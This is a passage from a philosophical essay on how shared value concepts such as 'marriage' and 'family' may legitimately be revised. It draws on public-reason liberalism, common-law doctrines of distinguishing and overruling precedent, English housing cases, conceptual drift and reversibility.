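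This is an argument from equality, so it qualifies as a public reason. But it could also apply to three people who want the same thing, or to two old friends who share a house and look after each other. Elizabeth Brake accepts this implication in *Minimal Marriage* (2010). She argues that a liberal state has good reason to support caring relationships but no public reason to favour romantic couples. Under her proposal, adults could exchange particular marital rights with one or more people of either sex, for example by naming one person as next of kin and sharing immigration rights with another. Macedo thinks there are public grounds for limiting marriage to two people. Polygamy has usually meant one man with several wives, and he associates it with inequality between the sexes and among men. Rawls allows for such an argument when he says that monogamy could be a legitimate aim if women's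 equality required it.

Brake seems to apply Rawls's restrictions more consistently than most defenders of two-person marriage. Macedo's argument gives a state some reason not to recognise polygamous marriages, but it hardly applies to the two friends. Girgis, George and Anderson are therefore right that equality alone does not settle who may marry. Someone still has to say which relationships are alike and why the likeness matters, but that does not make their own definition a public reason.

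On Gaus's view, their doctrine carries more weight. A citizen who believes it may have sufficient reason to reject the wider definition, but she cannot use the doctrine to justify the old definition to Ana.

### When the shared concepts are in dispute

These arguments about marriage all use other concepts, such as equality and children's welfare, as common ground, but people can disagree about those too. For instance, two citizens may agree that gratuitous harm is wrong but disagree about whether hate speech is harm. If public reason needs shared concepts, a group that redefines them could win an argument without giving its opponents a reason they recognise.

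The legal philosopher John Tasioulas raises a similar worry in *The inflation of concepts* (2021). He describes "conceptual overreach", in which a concept expands to absorb demands that are foreign to it. If human rights are demands that almost nothing may override, adding high-quality internet access to the list makes it harder to see what is special about them. Overreach can also obscure the absorbed idea, as when people start to regard mercy towards a convicted offender as something he has a right to. An opponent of same-sex marriage could make the same complaint about "marriage" or "equality".

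In *On Public Reason & Inflated Concepts*, Schliesser (2023) replies that any complaint that a concept has been inflated needs a baseline, and that Tasioulas picks the baselines that suit him. Tasioulas says that the rule of law traditionally meant formal requirements that enable people to comply with the law. The jurist A. V. Dicey, whose formulation many people treat as standard, began instead with a limit on power: the state may punish people only for a distinct breach of law established in the ordinary courts. Schliesser argues that accusing someone of inflation starts a new argument about the proper use of a word and may leave the original dispute unresolved. He does not insist that Dicey's baseline is the right one. He adds that ambiguity sometimes helps people form coalitions or keep the peace, and that public reason is not common ground today, because the elites to whom Tasioulas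 appeals plainly don't follow it. In a comment below the essay, he gives "marriage" as a concept that has been inflated in his lifetime and says he cannot see the objection.

Schliesser is right about baselines, and "foreign to the concept" would be a poor test of legitimacy, since each side would apply it to the other's definition. Tasioulas's examples are still useful without an original meaning to return to, because we can ask whether people who use the revised concept can still draw a distinction they need. If a list of human rights includes everything desirable, a government can no longer use it to decide what to protect first. By contrast, after same-sex marriage became legal, people could still talk about marriages between men and women, and a church could still celebrate only those.

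Rawls thinks the terms of public reason can change, since new political conceptions may appear and old ones may fade. He thinks this is important because otherwise groups whose claims arise from social change might get no political voice. He also sees no sharp line between a new conception and a new interpretation of an existing one. This makes piecemeal revision possible. People can dispute the meaning of "marriage" while keeping that of "equality" fixed, and later dispute "equality" using other concepts. A reformer who changes both at once, so that "equality" now simply means that any two adults may marry, gives her opponents no independent reason to accept the revision. The public-reason test should therefore require anyone who revises a value concept to argue in terms the other side already uses, in a sense they would recognise.

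That requirement is hardest to meet for "person", because people who disagree about whether a fetus or an animal is a person also disagree about whose interests count. Some critics conclude that public reason cannot answer such questions. Its defenders suggest postponing the decision, seeking a mutual accommodation or even deciding at random, rather than letting one side impose its doctrine. Any of these might be fair to the citizens taking part, but someone who believes the law fails to count a being as a person will not think it fair to everyone.

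## Changing a concept case by case: the rules of distinguishing precedent

Public-reason liberals limit the arguments people may use for revising a concept, but they say little about how much of it anyone may change at once. Common-law judges have detailed rules about this. They inherit many of their concepts from earlier judges, and most lack the power to discard them and start again.

Under the doctrine of stare decisis ("standing by things decided"), a court must treat certain earlier decisions as binding precedents, even if it thinks them mistaken. Only the ratio decidendi, the ruling on the law that settled the earlier case, is binding, not the judge's other remarks. A lower court cannot overrule a higher one, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, even the lowest court may distinguish a precedent instead of following it.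 Suppose a trustee wrongly gives away trust property, and a court rules that anyone who receives such property without paying must return it. In a later case, the recipient also paid nothing but has since used the property as security for a loan. The later court may decide that this difference matters and let her keep the property, while the first recipient must still return his.

In 1672 the English judge Sir John Vaughan held that a judge should not follow a decision she thinks wrong, since she would then wrong a second person merely because a court had wronged the first. *Precedent in English Law* (Leggatt 2024), a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, traces how English courts moved from that position to a much stricter view of precedent in the nineteenth century. The Stanford entry agrees with Vaughan that equal treatment is no reason to repeat a mistake, but finds predictability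 a better reason to follow precedent. Predictability matters for value concepts too. For example, a couple who rent their home need to know whether the law counts them as a family before one of them dies.

### Two conditions on narrowing a rule

On a common view, a court that distinguishes a precedent modifies the precedent's rule. This is puzzling, because a rule that judges could modify whenever they disliked the result would not constrain them. The legal philosophers Joseph Raz and A. W. B. Simpson answered with two conditions. The later court may only narrow the earlier rule, by adding requirements, and the narrowed rule must still support the result in the precedent case and in any later case that relied on the earlier rule.

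Horty (2025) illustrates the conditions with a household in which two parents, Jack and Jo, treat each other's decisions about their children as precedents. Emma, nine, has done her chores and homework but hasn't finished her dinner. She asks Jo if she can stay up and watch television, and Jo says yes, because Emma is nine. The next day Max, twelve, asks Jack the same thing. He has done his chores but has finished neither his homework nor his dinner, and Jack refuses because of the homework. When Max protests that children of nine and over may now stay up, Jack can distinguish Emma's case by changing the rule so that children of nine and over may stay up unless they haven't finished their homework. The new rule is narrower than Jo's but still lets Emma watch television.

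Jack could not have changed the rule to "girls may stay up". That would also keep Max from the television, but it would not narrow the rule, because it would let a seven-year-old girl stay up, and Jo's rule did not cover her. He also could not have changed it to "children of nine and over who have finished their dinner may stay up". That is narrower, but Emma had left her dinner too, so the new rule would no longer support Jo's decision.

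The conditions need their own justification. If Jack thinks he can improve the household's rules, why may he do so only in this way? Leggatt raises a similar doubt about real courts. He finds it unclear why a lower court should have any power to narrow a higher court's rules, and he doubts that lawyers think they are doing this when they distinguish a case.

### Ranking reasons instead of rewriting rules

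Horty's answer is that a precedent binds later courts through the way the earlier court ranked the reasons before it. He calls this the reason model. It describes a case by its factors (facts that favour one side or the other), the reason the court gave for its decision, and the outcome. The reason must consist of factors that favour the winner. Emma's and Max's cases look like this:

| | Factors for staying up | Factors against | Reason given | Outcome |
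|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | nine or older; chores done | dinner unfinished | nine or older | stays up |
| Max | nine or older; chores done | dinner unfinished; homework unfinished | homework unfinished | goes to bed |

*Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) gives the formal definitions. When a court decides for one side because of a reason R, it ranks R above every combination of opposing factors present in the case. Any larger set of factors for the winning side that includes R also ranks above those combinations. A body of decisions is inconsistent if it ranks one reason both above and below another. A court may make a new decision only if adding it to the existing ones keeps the whole body consistent.

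Jo let Emma stay up because of her age, although she had left her dinner. If "<" means "has lower priority than", Jo's ranking is:

dinner unfinished < nine or older

When Jack refuses Max because of the homework, he adds:

nine or older, with chores done < homework unfinished

These rankings are compatible. Unfinished homework outweighs age, and age outweighs an unfinished dinner. But if Jack refuses because of the dinner, he adds:

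nine or older, with chores done < dinner unfinished

If an unfinished dinner outweighs age and chores together, it also outweighs age alone, which reverses Jo's ranking. Jack may cite the unfinished dinner and homework together, because Jo never weighed that combination. If Max had done his homework, the unfinished dinner would be the only factor against him, and Jack would have to let him stay up.

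*Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* shows that the model based on rules and the model based on reasons are equivalent. This explains why Raz and Simpson's conditions are not arbitrary. Jack may make an exception for homework because Jo had no unfinished homework to consider, but he may not make one for dinner because she considered it and decided that it didn't matter enough. A judge who distinguished a precedent on a ground already present in it would in effect be saying that the earlier court weighed the reasons wrongly, and only a court with the power to overrule may act on that opinion.

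On this account, judges who never meet build up a shared ranking of reasons one dispute at a time, leaving gaps where no case has settled the matter. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) gives a separate value to situations in which either outcome would be consistent with past cases. Similarly, a shared concept at any given time has some things clearly inside it, some clearly outside, and some that nobody has yet had to decide.

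### Widening by analogy

Distinguishing can only narrow a rule. Jack can use it to take permission away from some of the children Jo's rule covered, but not to give permission to Emma's eight-year-old friend, whose case Jo's decision doesn't settle either way. If Jack lets the friend stay up because she is as sensible as Emma, he is arguing by analogy, which means treating a case in a certain way because someone treated a similar one that way.

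Analogies do not bind a court, which weighs them with other considerations. Their strength depends on whether the reason for the earlier decision also applies to the new case. The Stanford entry gives an example from the law of rape. Suppose courts have held that a woman does not validly consent to sex with a man who impersonates her husband, and a new case involves a man who impersonated a woman's boyfriend. If the reason for the earlier decision was that the woman agreed to intimacy with one particular person, it also applies to the new case. If the reason was that the man tricked her into adultery, which she had not agreed to, the analogy fails. A judge could therefore defend either changing the concept of consent or leaving it as it was, without contradicting the earlier decision.

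Judges may also refuse to extend a precedent because they think its reason is bad, although they could not distinguish it on that ground. While English law still held that a husband could not rape his wife, nobody proposed extending this immunity to unmarried men who lived with their partners. Judges are therefore much freer when they reason by analogy than when they distinguish precedents. This is a problem for anyone who wants incrementalism to restrain judges, because the most controversial revisions usually widen a concept.

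Narrowing a rule that excludes people from a concept can help to widen the concept. If a court limits a rule that unmarried partners are not family, some unmarried partners could then count as family, though the court still needs a positive reason to include them.

### Who counts as "family"

One long example comes from English housing law. From 1920 the Rent Acts let a member of a tenant's family who lived with the tenant take over the tenancy when the tenant died. Parliament did not define "family", so the courts' rulings on the word became precedents. By 1949 judges were asking whether an ordinary person would call the claimant a member of the tenant's family.

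In *Gammans v Ekins* (1950), a man had lived with the tenant for many years as if they were married. The Court of Appeal held that he was not a member of her family, and Lord Justice Asquith thought it an abuse of the English language to say that he was. Three years later, in *Hawes v Evenden*, the same court accepted that an unmarried woman who had two children with the tenant was a member of his family. The couple in *Gammans* had no children, so the court could reach this result without contradicting its earlier decision.

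Olive Fox's case, *Dyson Holdings v Fox* (1975), was much harder to reconcile with *Gammans*. She had lived with Jack Wright for 21 years, until he died in 1961. They were unmarried and childless, like the couple in *Gammans*. The Court of Appeal generally had to follow its own past decisions, but it decided in Fox's favour. Lord Denning thought *Gammans* was wrong and no longer binding. The other two judges held that the ordinary meaning of "family" had changed, and Lord Justice Bridge spoke of a "complete revolution" in attitudes to unmarried couples since 1950. Lord Justice James conceded that nobody could date the change to a particular year, but he was confident that it had happened by 1970 and thought it would be harsh to hold that Fox had not been family in 1961.

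Under Horty's model, *Dyson* contradicts *Gammans* if the only factors are facts about the couple, because the same factors led to opposite results. The two decisions are consistent only if a change in public attitudes counts as a new factor. Counting it is reasonable when the legal test refers to what ordinary people say. But a judge could use it against almost any old precedent on a value concept, and judges usually have to rely on their own impression of what ordinary people now think. *Dyson* looks more like overruling by a court that lacked the power to overrule than like an incremental change.

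*Fitzpatrick v Sterling Housing Association* (1999) fits the model better. Martin Fitzpatrick had lived with John Thompson, the tenant, for about 18 years and had nursed him after an accident left him severely disabled. By then the Rent Act also treated anyone who had lived with the tenant "as his or her wife or husband" as the tenant's spouse, and it gave a surviving spouse a more valuable tenancy than other relatives. The House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected Fitzpatrick's claim to be a spouse but held, by three votes to two, that he was a member of Thompson's family. Lord Nicholls argued by analogy from *Dyson*. Once the law accepted an unmarried man and woman in a stable relationship as family, he saw no rational ground for excluding two men or two women in such a relationship.

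The majority also had to distinguish *Carega Properties v Sharratt* (1979), in which the Lords had rejected the claim of a man who had shared a flat for years with a much older widow as her friend. They did so on the ground that Fitzpatrick and Thompson had been a couple. The dissenters' answer was also consistent with every earlier result, because the House had never decided whether it mattered that two partners were of the same sex.

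In *Ghaidan v Godin-Mendoza* (2004), Juan Godin-Mendoza claimed the spouse's tenancy that Fitzpatrick had failed to get. The House of Lords held, by four votes to one, that a same-sex partner could count as having lived with the tenant as a husband or wife. The couple's situation was not relevantly different from Fitzpatrick's, but the law had changed. The Human Rights Act 1998, in force since October 2000, required courts to read statutes compatibly with certain rights wherever possible, and the majority held that the old reading discriminated against same-sex couples. Lord Millett agreed about the discrimination but thought the new reading went beyond interpretation, and would have left any change to Parliament.

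Of these decisions, only *Hawes* and *Fitzpatrick* clearly have the structure that the common law's defenders describe. The judges in *Dyson* relied on a change in how people used the word "family", and those in *Ghaidan* relied on an Act of Parliament. Someone who looked only at the results might miss this difference and see a steady widening of the concept in small steps.

### Why unelected judges should move slowly

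A legislature can redefine "family" in one vote. *Certainty and Flexibility in the Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by another UK Supreme Court justice, explains why a court should not. Voters elect Parliament and can remove it, and Parliament has access to social research and to experts who can assess that research. Judges have no electoral mandate, and they hear only the evidence and arguments that the two parties choose to present. They have to justify their decisions from principles that people already accept. If each ruling stays close to earlier ones, judges rely less on their own opinions, and the losing party can see that the ruling follows from law that existed before the dispute.

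Sales accepts that judges should develop the common law. He argues that people obey the law partly because it broadly matches their sense of what is right, so a rigid common law would lose its legitimacy as that sense changes. He cites the political scientist James Scott, who argues for small steps when nobody can foresee all the consequences, because people can then notice surprises and undo mistakes. He also quotes Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court justice, who held that a court should generally be able to point to something that has changed before it accepts what courts previously rejected. The judges in *Dyson* could point to such a change, so their decision is easier to defend on this ground than by the rules of distinguishing.

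The argument about evidence is especially strong. The judges in *Fitzpatrick* knew a great deal about one household and the purpose of the Rent Act, but much less about how a wider concept of family would affect pensions or immigration, so they were wise to decide only what "family" meant in that Act. The argument about mandate is weaker, because judges who change a concept in small steps are still unelected, even though they have used a limited power with restraint.

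Restraint also has a drawback, because a court has to decide the case in front of it. If it waits for Parliament, it applies the existing concept in the meantime, and someone like the man in *Gammans* loses the right to stay in his home. Whether that loss is acceptable depends partly on how likely Parliament is to act, which we cannot judge from the size of the court's step.

### Who chooses the factors

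The reason model can test whether a decision is consistent with earlier ones only after somebody has listed the relevant factors, and it provides no way to choose them. Suppose that Emma asked on a Monday and Max on a Tuesday, and that Jack refused Max because it was Tuesday. If Tuesday counts as a factor, the refusal is consistent with Jo's decision, because she had never ranked age above it, but the reason is still silly. The Stanford entry therefore recommends also requiring that the new fact give the court a better justification for the opposite result than the facts of the precedent did on their own. But judges can easily disagree about whether a new fact meets this requirement.

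How judges describe a fact can also determine the result. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman became ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the House of Lords let her sue the manufacturer for negligence. Sales points out that later judges could have applied the ruling only to ginger beer, to all food and drink, or to manufactured goods in general. They read it widely, partly, he thinks, because most people believed careless manufacturers ought to compensate the consumers they injure. Judges can also read a precedent very narrowly. Leggatt recalls that Lord Denning disliked a decision about a paint shop and said it might bind the court if another such paint shop ever came along.

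Mullins examines a subtler way to escape a precedent. Suppose that Nora is ten, has no chores to do, and has left her dinner. Jo's reason for letting Emma stay up also covers Nora, and the dinner is the only factor against her, so Jack must let her stay up. But he might claim that Jo's decision depended on Emma's being nine and having done her chores. The decision would still let Emma stay up, but it would no longer cover Nora. Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation. The House of Lords did something similar to the doctrine of common employment, which protected employers from having to pay when one employee injured another. The Lords confined earlier decisions to employees engaged in the same activity.

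Mullins proves that if courts may do this freely, the reasons they give stop constraining anyone. A precedent then controls only later cases that are at least as strong on every factor. Horty regards the practice as disguised overruling, and Mullins defends it only as a limited form of overruling. They seem right to keep it separate from distinguishing. Jo gave her reason publicly, and Max and Nora were entitled to rely on it. If Jack wants to replace it, he should have to say so, and the household should judge his decision by the stricter standard for abandoning a precedent.

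Each of the housing cases depended on a choice of this kind. Asquith thought it decisive that the couple in *Gammans* were not married. The majority in *Fitzpatrick* thought it mattered that two people had shared their lives as a couple, which still excluded the widow's friend in *Sharratt*. Someone who thinks the Rent Act was meant to protect people who had made their home with the tenant could say that he should have won too. Incrementalism therefore depends on the other tests when a court adds or drops a factor. A judge who counts the partners' sex against them should have to explain what it has to do with keeping a bereaved person in their home, without relying on a doctrine the tenant has no reason to accept.

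## How small steps add up to unnoticed change

In 1950 an English judge thought it an abuse of language to call an unmarried partner a member of the tenant's family. By 2004 a man could take over his dead partner's tenancy on the same terms as a widow. Each court explained its own decision, but no court or parliament considered and approved the whole change. This is drift, a cumulative change in a concept that nobody decided on as a whole. Drift is a problem for the incrementalism test because people can justify every step without justifying the overall change.

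### From poison to motor cars

Edward Levi gave the classic example in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949). Under the nineteenth-century rule of "privity", a careless manufacturer generally owed nothing to an injured person who had no contract with him. *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852), reprinted in CALI's *Developments in Tort Law and Early Products Liability Law*, made an exception. Winchester's business had sold a jar of belladonna, a deadly poison, labelled as dandelion extract, a harmless medicine. Mary Ann Thomas's husband bought some from a druggist, and it made her seriously ill. New York's highest court let her recover damages from Winchester because mislabelled poison puts human life in imminent danger.

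Later New York courts had to decide what else was dangerous enough:

| Year | Product | Maker liable without a contract? |
|---|---|---|
| 1852 | mislabelled poison | yes |
| 1870 | flywheel of a circular saw | no |
| 1873 | steam boiler | no |
| 1882 | scaffold | yes |
| 1909 | coffee urn | yes |
| 1916 | car with a defective wheel | yes |

In 1870 the court contrasted the flywheel with poison, gunpowder and loaded rifles, which are dangerous by nature. By 1909 an exploding coffee urn counted as dangerous by nature, although an exploding boiler had not. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a driver who had bought his car from a dealer was injured when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that anything reasonably certain to endanger life and limb if negligently made is a thing of danger. This definition covers most products that can hurt anyone, so little remained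 of the privity rule. *Stare Decisis* (Fernandez and Ponzetto, 2010) points out that Cardozo nevertheless stressed continuity with *Thomas v. Winchester*.

Levi thought courts often search for a legal concept, sort cases under it for a while, and then stretch it until the word no longer helps them. "Inherently dangerous" once separated poison and guns from ordinary goods, but after *MacPherson* in 1916 it hardly separated anything. American courts came to accept that decision almost everywhere, so drift can lead to a result people are glad to have.

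### Why people miss it

A judge may see only a small step from a coffee urn to a car, even though the step from a jar of poison to a car would look large. Each case can resemble the one before it without resembling the first, so a court that always relies on its latest decision can move a long way. Stevens (2023) argues in *Precedent Slippery Slopes* that slippery-slope arguments, which people often dismiss as fallacies, are especially strong where precedent is binding.

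Early decisions can also have too much influence. If two courts with weak evidence happen to decide the same way, a third might reasonably follow them against its own view of the evidence. A fourth would then count three decisions, although the third added no information. Economists call this an information cascade. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) reports Talley's objection that cascades among judges require highly restrictive conditions, partly because written opinions let later courts see what earlier ones knew. Publishing reasons therefore gives courts some protection.

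Even well-informed judges can move the law in different directions, depending on who hears which case. Sigstad and Spamann, in *The Binding Force of Law*, treat the law as the set of rules that still fit all past decisions. In a concrete version of their example, one buyer sues over a five-year-old boiler and another over an eight-year-old one. If a judge who favours buyers hears the first case and a judge who favours makers hears the second, the first buyer wins and the second loses. A boiler's age then counts against buyers. If the judges swap cases, they still act lawfully, but age counts in the buyers' favour.

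Sigstad and Spamann add that a series of lawful decisions can turn an outcome that was once implausible into the only plausible one. Their model does not allow this unless somebody overrules a precedent, because each decision only removes rules from the set and so cannot reopen a settled question. If a concept comes to cover something that earlier courts clearly excluded, somebody has introduced a new factor, redescribed an old case or quietly overruled it.

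Legislatures and voters drift for other reasons. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will later make one you oppose. He asks how gun registration might lead to confiscation. People might come to see gun ownership as a privilege, or ignore registration as too small to fight. A victory could give gun-control campaigners momentum, and burdensome paperwork could reduce the number of voters who own guns. Police would also know from the register which houses to search, and it might give them legal grounds to do so. Volokh finds only these last two mechanisms, which would make confiscation easier to carry out, fairly plausible in this case.

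He also points out that even when two policies can be distinguished, one can lead to the other if later voters and judges don't draw the line there. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes* describes the claim that same-sex marriage will lead to polygamy as this kind of argument, which is psychological rather than logical. A good reason for limiting marriage to two people would allow a court to stop there, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

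### Where a long chain of rulings ends up

Fernandez and Ponzetto use a mathematical model to ask where case law goes if judges can always depart from precedent but find large departures harder to justify. The law is a threshold between 0 and 1, such as how dangerous conduct must be before someone is liable for it. Each judge has an ideal threshold. She also has to write an opinion that reconciles her ruling with the previous one, and the cost of that effort rises with the square of the distance she moves the law. Balancing the two, she chooses:

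new rule = (her ideal + *c* × old rule) / (1 + *c*)

Here *c* measures how hard it is to justify a change. If *c* is 3, each judge moves the rule a quarter of the way towards her ideal. After ten of these seemingly cautious rulings, the original rule has less than 6 per cent of the weight.

In the long run the law fluctuates around the average of the judges' ideals, wherever it started. It varies much less than those ideals do (with *c* at 3, its variance is a seventh of theirs), so litigants' outcomes depend less on which judge they get. Fernandez and Ponzetto conclude that case law tends towards efficient rules, but they assume that judges' biases cancel out, so that their average ideal is the efficient rule. For a concept such as family, the equivalent assumption would be that judges' average opinion is the right one, and the model gives no reason to believe that.

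Stricter limits on each step do not necessarily help. In another version of the model, judges may add new factors but may not reconsider how an earlier court used an old one. If judges disagree sharply enough and new distinctions take little enough effort to make, a judge eventually adds an irrelevant factor that makes either everyone or no one liable, and no later judge can reverse this.

### Dots, faces and research proposals

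Unlike judges, who have written records, the people tested in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (Levari and colleagues, 2018) had only their own sense of a concept to rely on. They saw a thousand dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For some participants, half the dots came from the blue part of the range throughout. For others, that share gradually fell to 6 per cent, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

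The shift occurred even when the experimenters warned participants about it, or told them to resist it and paid them for doing so. When blue dots became more common, people applied the word "blue" more narrowly. Other participants judged 800 computer-generated faces, and as threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral ones as threatening. In a third task, people decided which of 240 research proposals were ethical. As unethical proposals became rare, they began to reject innocuous ones.

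This shift in judgement need not be a mistake. An emergency doctor can sensibly treat a sprain as more urgent on a quiet night than after a train crash. Levari argued in a 2022 paper that an older theory explains the effect: people judge each item by its place among the others they have seen. On that view, participants may have kept the same idea of blue but compared each dot with a different set of dots.

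A follow-up by Lyu and colleagues (2021), *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions*, is more useful for preventing drift. As blue dots grew rare, participants widened "blue" as before if they got no feedback, but became stricter if they got feedback on their answers. An external standard thus stopped the widening, which warnings and money had failed to do, though people then erred in the other direction.

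### Concept creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam proposed in *Concept Creep* (2016) that psychology's concepts of harm have widened over decades. His examples were abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. A concept creeps horizontally when it takes in new kinds of case, as "bullying" did when researchers extended it from schoolchildren to office workers. It creeps vertically when it takes in milder cases, such as one-off, unintentional aggression.

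Researchers have since looked for vertical creep in large collections of text by rating the severity of the words that appear near a term. Baes and colleagues (2023) found that the words near "trauma" in psychology articles had become less severe, as Haslam would predict. But Xiao and colleagues (2023) found that the words near "anxiety" and "depression" had become more severe in academic and general writing since 1970, apparently because writers increasingly discussed both as disorders.

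The evidence is therefore mixed, and the method has a limit. If people start to describe ordinary worry as an anxiety disorder, the concept covers milder cases even though the word appears alongside more clinical terms. Word counts also can't show whether a wider concept is worse. Recognising emotional abuse as abuse probably helped many people. A session of judging dots is weak evidence that Levari's effect explains fifty years of concept creep in psychology, with milder harms filling the gap as severe ones became rarer.

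### The case for small steps all the same

Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman, gave the best-known defence of gradual change. He thought inherited institutions held more experience than any one generation could gather. *Partnering with the Dead to Govern the Unborn*, a chapter whose author does not share his conservatism, finds conceptual, psychological, moral and aesthetic arguments for precedent in his writings, and concludes that each has some philosophical drawback. But Burke did not recommend inattention. In a 1775 speech that Volokh quotes, he described how the American colonists judged a bad principle before feeling its effects.

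Karl Popper relied less on tradition in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that reformers should change one institution at a time because reforms have unexpected results, and reformers who rebuild everything at once cannot tell which change caused which result. Charles Lindblom added in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that officials who compare only policies that differ slightly need less theory and can often agree on a policy while disagreeing about values. He admitted that they might miss an excellent policy merely because no chain of small steps led to it.

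Popper's argument is the most useful for concept revision, but it only works if somebody checks the results. A court that widens the definition of "family" a little and never checks the effects moves slowly without learning anything.

Slow change can itself be a serious wrong. In 1949 an English judge held that a husband could be guilty of raping his wife if magistrates had ordered the couple to separate. Later judges added a few more exceptions, but the House of Lords didn't abandon the husband's immunity until 1991, so most wives had no protection for those 42 years. Martin Luther King Jr. criticized delay more generally in his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), writing that "Wait" had almost always meant "Never".

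Small steps make sense when people are unsure where to stop. Nobody could plausibly have thought that reform should stop at a law that protected only separated wives, so caution gained very little. Popper wanted reformers to start with the most urgent evils, and ending one unjust immunity outright is still piecemeal reform in his sense. Reformers should therefore set aside the incrementalism test when a grave harm is continuing and the intermediate positions are no easier to defend than the old rule.

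### Comparing the concept with its starting point

Where small steps are appropriate, people can guard against drift by periodically comparing the current concept with an earlier version. To do this, they need a record of what the concept used to cover and why. They can ask whether they would accept the whole change if someone proposed it today in a single step. If they would, they should say so openly and give their reasons; otherwise, they should stop or undo the change.

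The earlier concept serves only to measure how far people have moved, so it doesn't have to be the correct one. Disputes about a concept's true original meaning therefore matter less here than when someone complains that a concept has been inflated. Regular reviews might also make small steps easier to agree on. Volokh observes that people sometimes block a good proposal because they fear what will follow, and that a firm constitutional right can reassure them. A review with the power to stop later steps might reassure them too.

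Suppose the New York court had reviewed its category of "inherently dangerous" products every twenty years. In 1872 it would have found little change, since it had just refused to add the flywheel. In 1892 it would have found that the scaffold had been added. Poison is dangerous even when properly prepared, but a scaffold is dangerous only if it is badly built. The court would have noticed that it was now asking what a product might do if defective, which is essentially the test Cardozo announced in 1916. By 1912 it would also have had to explain why a coffee urn was inherently dangerous and a steam boiler was not.

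A review in 1892 would probably not have saved the privity rule, and there were good reasons to abandon it. But the court would have had to defend a new general rule instead of one more exception. That argument partly took place 24 years later, when Chief Judge Willard Bartlett dissented in *MacPherson*. He wrote that at eight miles an hour, a bad wheel was no more dangerous on a car than on a horse-drawn carriage, and that courts had never held carriage makers liable to strangers. Cardozo replied that precedents from the days of the stagecoach did not fit modern travel.

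## Reversibility: overruling, provisional decisions and what cannot be undone

A revision passes the reversibility test if people could undo it after coming to think it was a mistake. If they couldn't, comparing the concept with an earlier version would be of little use. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Gutmann and Thompson treat reversibility as a defining feature of deliberative democracy, and complain that even most deliberative democrats neglect it.

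Under their principle of provisionality, a decision must stand for some time, because people deliberate to settle what the government will do, but it must be open to challenge at some later point. They give two reasons for allowing challenges. First, people's judgement and methods of deciding are imperfect, so a decision that looks sound today may look less justified after new evidence emerges. Second, most political decisions leave some people on the losing side, and those people are more likely to accept a result if they have a chance to reverse or modify it.

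Their main example comes from Oregon, where in the early 1990s a commission ranked several hundred conditions and treatments to decide which ones the state would fund for poor residents. It relied mainly on cost-benefit calculations and placed capping a tooth well above removing an appendix. After a public outcry, the commission consulted community meetings and produced a new list, which most observers thought was better. The commission could easily reverse its decision because the first list was still only a proposal.

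Provisional decisions can still become settled. Gutmann and Thompson don't want every generation to reargue slavery. They regard that question as closed because the answer has withstood challenge and there is no reason to think it could not do so again.

In *The Provisionality of Deliberative Democracy*, Imbrisevic objects that provisionality hides a moral gap between deliberation and decision. At some point the majority stops arguing and imposes its view on people who still disagree, and a promise of further argument does not justify doing that to them now. This seems right. Provisionality can add to reason-giving but cannot replace it, because a couple whom the state refuses a marriage licence need a reason at the time, and the chance of a later reversal is worth little to a group too small ever to win a vote.

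### Legal, practical and conceptual reversibility

A revision is legally reversible if someone has the power to restore the old rule. The British Parliament can repeal a statute by a simple majority. A ruling on the meaning of the US Constitution stands until the Supreme Court overrules it or the country amends the Constitution, which requires three-quarters of the states to agree.

Practical reversibility depends on whether restoring the old rule would also restore people's circumstances. Opposite changes to the same rule can therefore differ greatly in how reversible they are. A parliament that abolishes the death penalty can later reinstate it, but repealing a reinstated death penalty does not bring back the people executed under it.

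Conceptual reversibility is the easiest kind to overlook. People can lose the old concept and then be unable to say what is wrong with the new one. Victor Klemperer described young Germans who had this problem after the war. They still used "heroism" in the Nazi sense, although no law kept them from returning to the older meaning.

A change to a concept is conceptually reversible if people can still understand the old concept and argue for it, even if few accept it. Hardly anyone now believes that an insult to a gentleman's honour calls for a duel, but readers of nineteenth-century novels can understand that belief and could argue for it. People can also still understand and argue for the old definition of marriage. A government that removed a word's earlier meaning from schoolbooks and punished people for using the word that way would put conceptual reversibility at risk, even if its parliament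 could quickly repeal the new definition.

### How courts go back

For much of the twentieth century, the House of Lords refused to overrule its own decisions. *Departing from Precedent*, a lecture Reed (2023) gave as president of the UK Supreme Court, explains that the judges accepted some individual hardship to avoid having every question argued again. In practice, they avoided precedents they disliked by distinguishing them on weak grounds, which made the law less certain.

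The Lord Chancellor, Gardiner (1966), ended this with an announcement known as the Practice Statement. The Lords would still treat their past decisions as normally binding, but would depart from one "when it appears right to do so". They would bear in mind the danger of retrospectively disturbing contracts, property settlements and tax arrangements, and the special need for certainty in criminal law. This caution matters because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, overruling normally changes the law for the past as well as the future. People who relied on the old rule can therefore find that they were wrong to do so.

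The judges have used the power sparingly. Burrows (2024), in *Precedent and Overruling in the UK Supreme Court*, counts 14 cases in which the House of Lords expressly relied on it between 1966 and 2009, and only three in its successor, the Supreme Court. He thinks two considerations matter most: how clearly wrong the earlier decision was, and how much disruption overruling it would cause. It isn't enough that today's judges would have decided differently. Reed, drawing on an earlier case, explains that if one majority could replace a tenable view with another, a later majority could restore the original, and nothing would ever be settled. The Supreme Court usually sits in panels of five, but it sits with at least seven judges when a party asks it to overrule a precedent.

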